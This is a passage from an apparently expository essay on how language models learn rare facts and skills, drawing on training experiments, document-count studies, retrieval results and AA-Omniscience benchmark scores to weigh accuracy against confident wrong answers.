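A network with room for four features uses all four for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, while a network with room for five also learns the rare task's main feature. More data of the same kind doesn't change the ranking of the features, and in the experiments, training for ten times as long didn't help. The networks learned features in close to the predicted order. Complex tasks are at a similar disadvantage to rare ones because their strength is spread over many weak features.

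To see what happens between encounters, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in one concentrated batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. A narrow network picked up the task briefly, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next batch arrived. They call this an "update-and-forget loop". In their simplest case, two tasks compete for one neuron, and the share of progress on the rare task that survives *G* updates from the common task is approximately:

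e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. At a learning rate of 0.001, about 14% of the progress survives 1,000 updates and 0.25% survives 3,000.

Wide networks avoid the loop because they soon learn the common tasks almost completely. The small error left on those tasks causes only weak updates, so progress on the rare task lasts until its next examples arrive. This could explain the threshold that Chang and colleagues inferred.

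Huang and colleagues then tested the idea in language models. They trained versions of OLMo with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of its usual training text, and added examples of two artificial tasks. For each task, they picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, each example is two of these tokens followed by a label for whether the first token's number is smaller, such as "address analyze pony", where "pony" is one of the two labels. In modular addition, the third token's number is the sum of the first two, ignoring hundreds, so 73 and 58 give 31. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half of them out of training as a test.

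The highest frequency was about 1,000 examples per batch (7.8 × 10⁻³ in the paper's units), and the lowest was one every ten batches (2.4 × 10⁻⁸). Over a full run of about 50,000 batches, the lowest rate supplies about 5,000 examples, enough for each example in the training half to appear about once.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and they correctly answered examples kept out of training, which they could not have memorised. To compare two tokens it has never seen together, a model has to work out the hidden order from other pairs. Huang and colleagues located this order inside a trained model, along a single direction in the activity of its first layer. When they changed a token's position along that direction, the model's answer changed as predicted 96% of the time. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models generalised, and only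 at the higher frequencies.

This is good evidence that rare text can teach a model a general skill as well as a list of answers. Huang and colleagues also add to Feldman's case for memorisation by suggesting that larger models generalise because they retain individual examples long enough to combine them into a rule.

The researchers looked for interference by comparing gradients, the directions in which training pushes the parameters. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would improve performance on the task, using a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 0.00008, give or take 0.02, so ordinary text barely disturbed its progress on the task. The 20-million-parameter model averaged 0.10, give or take 0.09, because ordinary text kept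 shifting the neurons that the task relied on.

These measurements fit the explanation, but models of different sizes also differ in other ways. An experiment by Huang and colleagues tests the explanation more directly. They kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the gap between groups of them from 1 batch to 100. Longer gaps led to higher error, as the explanation predicts.

Huang and colleagues present interference as one cause among several, since larger models may also represent more or learn more from each example. They did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long. They varied complexity only in the simple networks, because complexity is hard to define for natural tasks. The frequencies they inserted matched those of tasks that OLMo learns from ordinary text, so extremely rare skills might behave differently. They note that a developer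 who wants one particular skill may find it cheaper to add more examples of it than to train a larger model.

### When an uneven mixture helps

In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that balancing the training data so that rare skills appear as often as common ones can worsen performance on problems that require several skills at once. In one experiment, models had to give the result of four arithmetic operations without writing out the steps. Each operation with its number, such as "+3", counted as a skill. Some models trained on a balanced mixture of skills and others on a power-law mixture, in which the skills' frequency ranks were assigned at random. The power-law models did better even on a balanced test, which should have favoured the models trained on the balanced mixture.

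The difference was larger when the models had to follow a series of rearrangements of five objects. The power-law model learned this almost perfectly, while the balanced one failed to. Power-law training also helped with artificial school maths problems and with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?"

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simpler task. Each of *d* skills has a hidden value of +1 or −1, and the model sees only the product of *k* of these values. When the skills are equally common and all their values are unknown, a product gives almost no information about any one value. If a few skills are very common, the model learns their values first. It can then work out another skill's value from any product in which that value is the only unknown.

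If there are d skills and each problem uses k of them, balanced training needs on the order of d^(k/2) examples, or a comparable amount of computation, ignoring constants and logarithms. Training on a power law with exponent *a* needs about d^(2a) examples. With 100 skills, eight per problem and an exponent of 1.5, balanced training needs about 100 million examples and power-law training about 1 million.

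The uneven distribution of skills in human writing may therefore help a model learn the rare ones, provided that they occur together with common ones. But the rarest skills were still the slowest to improve at the end of training, and a steeper power law slowed them further. The mechanism also does not help a model learn a rare fact such as a dose limit. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Shift is Good* that training in different proportions from the test can help even when the parts of the mixture are unrelated. Matching the training mixture to the expected questions is therefore not always best for separate facts either.

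### What data curation removes

Developers discard most web text before training begins. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a reproduction of the well-known RefinedWeb filter kept 13% of the data. If a filter kept 13% of documents at random, a fact that appears in one document would survive 13% of the time, a fact in ten documents 75% of the time, and a fact in 50 documents almost always. Heavy filtering is therefore most likely to remove the rarest facts. But each surviving document makes up nearly eight times its former share of the text, and Gu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model may learn more from fewer facts repeated more often.

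Real filters remove some topics more than others. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a method for selecting training text from the web, reports that one filter removed a further 24.8% of documents. It removed online communities, games and reference pages at well above the average rate, but very little about religion or clothing. The counts are only by topic, so they can't be used to tell which facts survived. But mechanics and patients describe odd cases in online communities, so losses there could matter more for unusual problems than their share of the text suggests. The finished collection still contained a higher proportion of biology, finance and reference material than the datasets it was compared with.

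Two papers give some support for filtering lightly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that small high-quality collections are too uniform for pretraining. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* describes pretraining as "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is probably less of a threat. It leaves one copy of each passage, so a passage that appears only once survives and makes up a slightly larger share of the remaining text. A fact that appears in five identical copies loses four of them. But Chang and colleagues found that models forget exact repeats faster than reworded ones, and they argue that deduplication helps models retain facts.

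Developers also train on synthetic text, written by other models. Gu and colleagues condensed Wikipedia biographies into short entries with a name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the original text. When the entries were 30% as long as the originals, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A model that rewrites documents in this way can preserve their rare facts, but one that writes from memory can pass on only what it has learned, so a training set written mostly from memory would probably lose much of the tail. None of these experiments measured that loss.

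### From small models to frontier models

The general pattern also seems to hold in models that weren't trained for these experiments. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defends the use of invented biographies by citing evidence that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large models do. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall in finished language models also improves with model size and topic frequency. Gu and colleagues found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families generally reached good recall on less popular subjects.

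The exact numbers are less likely to carry over to frontier models, which are much larger and train on far more text. The models in the main experiments on frequency and forgetting had at most 7 billion parameters. Suppose a developer makes both the model and its training text ten times larger. A fact that still appears only once has a tenth of its former share of the text, while the threshold for learning it falls to about a fourteenth, if Gu and colleagues' exponent still applies. The fact's share relative to the threshold therefore rises only about 1.4 times. This calculation applies the formula well beyond the sizes they tested, but it suggests why growth alone may be a slow way to get models to learn facts that appear only once.

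Experiments on artificial text can understate or overstate how well models learn rare facts from real text. An invented birthday is unrelated to anything else, whereas a real drug often resembles others in its class, which helps a model somewhat to remember its dose limit. But template sentences are also much cleaner than a scanned manual or a rambling forum thread, so their facts may be easier to learn. Gu and colleagues expect thresholds to be less sharp in real collections, where some facts are easier to learn than others.

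The comparison task of Huang and colleagues followed one strict rule, and the training data contained about 5,000 examples of it in an identical format even when it was rarest. A hospital pharmacist's method for estimating how much of a drug is removed by dialysis may appear in only a few dozen documents, each with its own wording and assumptions. The results of Huang and colleagues make it plausible that a large enough model could learn such a method, but they do not show how large it would have to be.

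## Counting documents in the training text, and adding search

Researchers can also study facts that people really ask about. They take a finished model whose training text is public, count the documents relevant to each question, and compare the counts with the model's answers. The questions are more natural than those about invented biographies, but researchers don't control how often each fact appears, so common and rare facts may differ in other ways too.

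### From a question to a document count

Kandpal and colleagues did this with two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the second of which is drawn from Google searches. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by running an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

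A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were no help. Simpler counts predicted accuracy less well. Among questions with fewer than five documents mentioning both the subject and the answer, the number of documents naming only the subject (Dante), or only the answer (Florence), did not predict accuracy.

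BLOOM, the largest model tested, has 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000. Smaller BLOOM models and another open family, GPT-Neo, showed the same trend with lower accuracy. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Even then, BLOOM correctly answered a quarter of the questions with about ten documents counted as relevant, of which perhaps three or four stated the answer.

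### Taking the documents away

To test whether the documents cause the knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They chose 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every relevant document, about 30% of the collection. They then trained a new model on the rest.

Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model already got most of those wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn common facts from documents, but it provides little evidence about how much five documents help a model learn a rare fact. The training experiments with invented facts are better evidence for that.

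### A model with a quintillion parameters

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They took the questions in the Natural Questions dataset that had fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training text, and plotted BLOOM's accuracy on them against the logarithm of model size. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98), so each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of percentage points. By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match human accuracy.

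That estimate is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, and it was projected from models that differed in size by a factor of about 300. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion parameters, a thousand times fewer, and the estimate varied with the models and questions used. The paper also gives reason to doubt that collecting more text would help much. Five training collections gathered by different methods covered the same facts in similar proportions, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one is usually rare in the others.

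The projection assumed that developers would keep training models in much the same way. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports a large gain from changing the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters was trained four times over on a trillion tokens of reworked Wikipedia material and a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above that of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A projection based on size alone would have shown no improvement, because the number of parameters stayed the same.

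Other comparisons also show that size is only part of the explanation. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), which tests how much models can state about a subject, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion total parameters, scored below a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion, though scores rose with size within each family. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a log-linear relationship between model size and knowledge of rare facts to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. The log-linear relationship has therefore held up better than the forecast drawn from it. Larger models learn more rare facts, but developers have also found ways to help models of the same size learn more of them.

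### Popularity as a substitute for counting

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views instead of counting documents. This let them test GPT-3, whose training text is not public.

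Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every kind of fact, and the relationship was stronger in larger models. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000. Mallen and colleagues concluded that making models larger mostly helps with popular subjects, whereas Kandpal and colleagues had found that it helped considerably with rare ones. Mallen and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had included too few obscure subjects to show the problem.

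Some questions did not fit the pattern because models could guess the answer. A person's name often suggests a nationality, so accuracy on questions about countries was high regardless of popularity. The link between popularity and accuracy was clearest for facts that are harder to guess, such as occupations and directors.

Law offers a more practical test. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sampled 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of American federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries about them to four models. Some questions were about basic details, such as who wrote the majority opinion, and others were about the content of the decision. On questions with checkable answers, GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

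The models made errors least often on Supreme Court cases, more often on appeals court cases and most often on district court cases. Within the Supreme Court, they did better on cases that were more central in the network of citations between decisions. For three of the four models, the improvement was steepest above the 90th percentile of centrality. The models made the most errors on the oldest and newest cases.

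Models are known to train on the text of American decisions, so an obscure ruling may well be in the training text. But it lacks the discussion that a famous ruling gets in later judgments, textbooks and news articles. This would fit the evidence that models learn a fact better from several differently worded accounts. Part of the difference between courts, however, comes from the questions. When a model is asked which court decided a case, it can tell the level of court from the citation in the question. That leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case and 94 for a district court case.

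The models did worst on cases from the appeals court for the District of Columbia. This result is harder to explain, because lawyers generally regard that court as the most influential of its kind. Prominence among specialists may be a poor guide to what a model has learned.

### Newer counts on open training text

Since 2025, researchers have repeated these counts on models with fully public training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall in OLMo across many languages, starting early in training. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched 97 million educational web pages for the answers to Natural Questions and a second question set, SQuAD, and used another model to discard accidental matches. Models with about 2 billion parameters trained on those pages were more than twice as accurate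 on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. Models with 561 million parameters answered almost no questions correctly, regardless of how many documents supported the answer.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested what OLMo 2 retains about subjects that appear exactly once in its training text. They searched the text for such names, had another model write multiple-choice questions from the passages, and compared OLMo 2's scores with its scores on questions about common subjects. They also asked about events after the model's release. Random guessing would score 25%.

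| Model size | Subjects appearing once | Common subjects | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 54% | 87% | 34% |
| 13 billion | 61% | 88% | 38% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 92% | 44% |

The scores for subjects that appear once are surprisingly high, and they are the best evidence in these studies that a model can learn something usable from one mention. But a model can often rule out implausible options without knowing the answer. Ye and colleagues kept only the later events on which all three models failed in 11 attempts each without options, and the models still beat chance once they saw the options. From the smallest model to the largest, scores rose by 14 or 15 percentage points for subjects that appear once and by about 10 for later events. Much of the apparent gain in rare knowledge may therefore be better guessing, although the two sets of questions differ too much for an exact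 comparison.

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) started with 700 sentences written by models, checked whether each was correct, and counted how often its subject and object appeared together in a reference collection. Of the sentences whose subject and object never appeared together, 24% were correct, compared with 81% of those whose subject and object did so at least 20 times. The gap is partly due to the errors themselves, because a sentence that credits a film to the wrong director pairs two names that few people have reason to mention together.

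They then used the counts in post-training, rewarding sentences with frequent pairings and penalising those with none. Accuracy improved for all six models on all five tests, by an average of 8 points on PopQA but only about 2 on SimpleQA. This kind of reward penalises a true statement about something obscure in the same way as a false one.

### What search changed

A model that has not retained a rare fact may still be able to answer correctly when given a text that contains it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, and the models did best on the rarest questions. When a search program chose three paragraphs instead, the models were still more accurate than when answering from memory at every document count, with the largest gains on rare questions.

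Mallen and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a search program did better on PopQA than GPT-3 without one. Search also raised GPT-3's accuracy by 7 percentage points. It corrected a wrong answer on 17% of questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. GPT-3 was right both with and without search on 24% of questions and wrong both ways on 49%.

The quality of the retrieved text explains most of this. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where search helped and 14% of the cases where it did harm. Search did harm mainly on questions about popular subjects, because GPT-3 already answered many of them correctly without it, and for those the retrieved text could only introduce errors.

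Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only when the subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each kind of fact. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write background passages for itself, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3, because fewer questions needed long passages of added text.

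These experiments used a single paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while a current assistant can run several searches and compare the pages. The rule also works only for a named subject with a Wikipedia page, so it is easy to apply to a film but not to an engine fault or a set of symptoms.

Search programs have trouble with the long tail too. Many of them use embeddings, which represent a question and a passage as lists of numbers and treat similar lists as a match. A neural network learns these representations from text, so it may represent obscure names poorly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the top ten passages for a PopQA question contained the answer:

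| Search method | Rare subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 63% | 54% |
| Contriever, which uses embeddings | 52% | 80% |
| NV-Embed, which uses embeddings | 55% | 90% |
| RPDR, Contriever with extra training | 75% | 81% |

Keyword search does better than standard embeddings on rare subjects, probably because unusual names work well as keywords. Zhang and colleagues trained the embedding model Contriever on roughly 22,000 additional questions about obscure subjects, which made it better at handling names such as John X and John XIX. It still handled unusual spellings poorly, so they recommend using keyword search for those.

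### What a model must know before it searches

In all these tests the question names its subject, so the question itself works well as a search query. Unusual problems often come without a name, and someone has to think of a possible explanation before looking it up. For example, if a patient has burning pain in the feet and is losing hair, a search for the foot pain mostly finds pages about diabetes and other common causes. A model that has only weakly learned the link between thallium and hair loss could suggest thallium poisoning, even if it could not reliably state the treatment.

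This demands less of the model's memory than answering from it. The model only needs to know enough to put thallium on a list of possibilities, and the search can supply the details. The multiple-choice results of Ye and colleagues suggest that such partial knowledge may be fairly common for rare subjects, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. But their models chose from four supplied options, whereas a model given a patient's symptoms has to come up with the options itself.

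Knowledge also helps a model read what it finds. Gu, Jedidi and Lin gave their models passages containing the answers to SQuAD questions. One of the best models answered 78% correctly when the training text also contained the answer and 74% when it did not. The difference is small, and the questions in the first group might have been easier. Irrelevant text had a larger effect. On Natural Questions, a model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 23% from memory and 49% with the right passage. It scored 38% when four irrelevant passages separated the right one from the question. Much larger models are probably better at ignoring irrelevant text, but a search on an obscure topic is also more likely to return irrelevant text.

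*Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that learns from the start of pretraining to write search queries for knowledge it lacks, and reports that the benefits persist through post-training. This is close to Karpathy's proposal for a small model that looks up facts.

### When the only page is wrong

Suppose a web page gives the maximum dose of a rarely used drug as 50 milligrams when the correct figure is 5. For a common drug, dozens of other pages would give the correct dose. If each page independently had a 2% chance of such an error, an answer based on one page would be wrong 2% of the time, and an answer based on a majority of three pages about 0.1% of the time. But a rare fact may appear on fewer than three pages, or the other two may have copied the first.

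Search does not solve this problem. If the page was in the training text, the model may have memorised the wrong figure, as Feldman's theory predicts for a good learner. When the model searches, it finds the same page, which appears to confirm the figure. This agreement is weak evidence because the memory and the search result come from one source.

None of these studies tests what happens when the only page on a topic is wrong. The closest evidence is the 10% of PopQA questions on which GPT-3 answered correctly from memory but incorrectly after search gave it an unhelpful paragraph. On an obscure subject, the model would usually have no correct answer in memory to compare with the page. Searching only for obscure subjects is sensible on average, but it therefore makes a model depend on search where it is least able to notice a mistake.

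A model can sometimes use related knowledge to catch a wrong figure. If it knows the doses of similar drugs, it might notice that 50 milligrams is ten times too high, as a pharmacist might. It cannot check an arbitrary fact such as a birthday this way. A link to the page also lets the user see who published the figure and look for the original study, although someone in a hurry may not.

Disagreement between sources is a milder form of the problem. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions from 22 fields about obscure matters on which sources disagree. A model that learned only one account could present a disputed claim as settled.

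### What document counts cannot settle

A document count only roughly measures what a model had the chance to learn. It includes irrelevant documents and can miss relevant ones that use another name or a pronoun. Ye and colleagues searched for exact names, so a subject counted once may have appeared elsewhere under a different spelling. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models answered more accurately when training passages named the people or things explicitly, so two documents with the same fact may not be equally useful.

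The counts are least reliable for the rarest facts. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents because the entity linker had probably made an error, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) excluded zero counts for similar reasons. For commercial models, researchers have to use public text as a substitute for the training text, so *Blind Men and the Elephant* treats its findings as associations.

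Rare questions may also be harder for reasons unrelated to frequency. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking at how well people answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the rarest questions, so these were not more confusing to read. But the models had to answer from memory, so the comparison cannot show whether rare answers are harder to memorise or to guess.

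In medicine, models' lower scores on rare facts may partly reflect how the questions are scored. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) found that models recalled rare biomedical facts less well, but also that questions about these facts often have several correct answers. A disease may be linked to many genes, for example, so a test that expects one gene could mark a model wrong for naming another. Removing documents and retraining avoids such problems because it compares answers to the same question, but it is expensive and has been informative only for facts the original model knew.

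These studies also deal almost entirely with facts. Ye and colleagues included school mathematics, where having seen a problem in training made much less difference. Their largest model solved 90% of problems from its training text on the first attempt, 88% of similar problems it had not seen, and 83% when the names and numbers were changed. For factual questions, the gap between seen and unseen material was 30 to 40 points. This shows that document counts matter much less once a model has learned a general method, but not that models acquire rare skills, because school mathematics is common in training text.

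## How often models answer niche questions correctly from memory

Developers of the strongest models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot count the documents behind an answer. But outsiders can test the models on hard questions from many specialist fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of 36 models for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI systems. Only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. A year later, the leading models give at least three right answers for every wrong one, though they differ widely in how readily they guess.

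### Writing 6,000 expert questions

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 turned facts from authoritative publications into questions with short, exact answers. For example, one question was about the heating value of coal coke in millions of Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer was 24.8.

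The program then revised its own questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depends on one particular page rather than on knowledge of Python. It also filtered out questions that were too similar and tried each question on models from several companies to keep the set difficult.

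Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, but the facts such questions test are not always rare in the training text. For example, a detail of a popular programming library may be unknown to most programmers even though it appears in thousands of copies of the library's manual. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, so the results provide little evidence about the linguistic and cultural parts of the long tail.

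Models answer without search, documents or other tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, 24.8 is graded correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect.

The grading gives no credit for a useful hint. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model says it does not know who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The response counts as not attempted, even though the correct answer is Ginet and a reader could quickly check both names with a search engine.

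### Three scores from the same answers

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* not attempted. Jackson and colleagues calculate:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score ranges from −100 to 100. A model gains a point for each right answer and loses one for each wrong answer. A model that declined every question would therefore score 0, which would have ranked fourth at launch.

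The hallucination rate is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it does not give the chance that an answer is wrong. At launch, Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Out of 100 questions, it would answer 16 correctly and 22 incorrectly (26% of the other 84). GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it would answer 39 correctly and 49 incorrectly.

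For somebody reading a single answer, the useful figure is the share of definite answers that are right, c / (c + i). This was 42% for Haiku and 44% for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave the right answer far more often than Haiku, but it also guessed far more often when it did not have the answer, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

### A year of progress

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the best accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the best accuracy to 54% and the best net score to 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, but its hallucination rate was 88%.

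On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than Fable 5, so both models had a net score of 43.4.

Part of the rise since launch comes from changes in grading. Fable 5 had a net score of 40 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in June. In August, it updated the grading of several tests, which raised scores slightly, and Fable 5's score rose to 43. The selection of questions probably accounts for more of the rise. The program kept the set difficult by trying questions on 2025 models, so it tended to keep questions those models got wrong. This put the 2025 models at a disadvantage compared with newer ones. But neither effect seems large enough to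 explain most of a rise from 39% to 67%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. It cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy for models and 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. With 3,000 questions, a net score like Fable 5.1's has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could be due to chance, but Carbon's lead is probably real.

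All three models came out before November 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. These newer models hold the top three places on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of that index. The company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) attributes Neon's one-point gain over Carbon to office work, visual reasoning and coding. A higher overall rank is therefore weak evidence that a model knows more obscure facts.

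### What the scores mean for a user

The published scores are enough to work out how many answers were wrong. Fable 5.1 has 68 right answers per 100 questions and a net score of 46, so it gives 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers. For Carbon, the net score and the hallucination rate of 11% give an equation for the number of right answers:

c − 0.11 · (100 − c) = 54

This makes *c* about 58.6 and the number of wrong answers about 4.6. The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. Figures are per 100 questions, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

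| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Definite answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

If a pharmacist asked Fable 5.1 a hundred questions of this difficulty, it would give 90 definite answers. Of these, 22 would be wrong, and nothing in the answers themselves would show which ones. Carbon would give 63 definite answers, about five of them wrong, and leave the other 37 questions wholly or partly open. It would answer about ten fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but its definite answers would be much more reliable.

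Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses *w* points. The two models then tie when *w* is about 0.54. Below that, Fable 5.1 is more useful, because its nine or so extra right answers outweigh its 17 extra wrong ones. This could be the case when someone is listing possible poisons before a cheap blood test. For a dose limit, where a wrong answer might do ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, only Carbon does more good than harm.

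The official net score sets *w* at 1. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might use 0.5, which would put Fable 5.1 at 57 and Carbon at 56. The ranking of today's best models therefore depends on how heavily the score penalizes errors, and users could reasonably choose different penalties.

A model that declines to answer when unsure is more attractive when search is available, because "I don't know" naturally prompts a lookup and a confident wrong answer doesn't. The model still needs enough knowledge to choose its search terms. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a model that doesn't recognise "MCP" as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, searches for "Multi Client Persistence".

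Model rankings also vary by field. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in the sciences and sixteenth overall. Someone choosing a model for tax law would learn more from the law scores than from these averages, and more still from testing models on tax questions whose answers they already know.

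### Model size

Among models with published parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on niche questions clearly rises with size. The studies that count documents found the same. Outside researchers can't check this directly for most commercial models, because their sizes are secret.

Larger models did not have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less, with a hallucination rate of 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, also beat some larger models on net score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* also separates accuracy from guessing to explain the result for Gemini 3 Pro, which was very accurate but guessed often.

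Around August 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the original test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, even if it gets few right. The lowest rate on version 1.1 is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon. Argon's net score is no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, so its accuracy can be at most about 48%. Argon therefore rarely guesses but still answers many questions correctly, which suggests that developers can train large models to guess less without waiting for models that can answer everything.

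### Other tests of obscure knowledge

OpenAI built SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from short questions chosen because GPT-4 tended to get them wrong. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and checking answers against sources. Models again answer without tools. Google reported a score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, well above the model's 54% on AA-Omniscience. A model's score can thus depend heavily on which obscure facts a test contains.

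SuperGPQA, by Du, Yao and colleagues (2025), covers 285 graduate disciplines, including branches of agriculture, light industry and the service trades that most tests leave out. It has 26,529 multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options. The best model in the original paper, DeepSeek-R1, answered 61.8% correctly without tools in early 2025. That model is now several generations old, so its score is best read as a lower bound for current models. The score was already well above the roughly 10% expected from guessing, which shows that the model had some knowledge of neglected fields. But answer options help a model that half remembers a fact, and many of the questions require calculation as well as memory.

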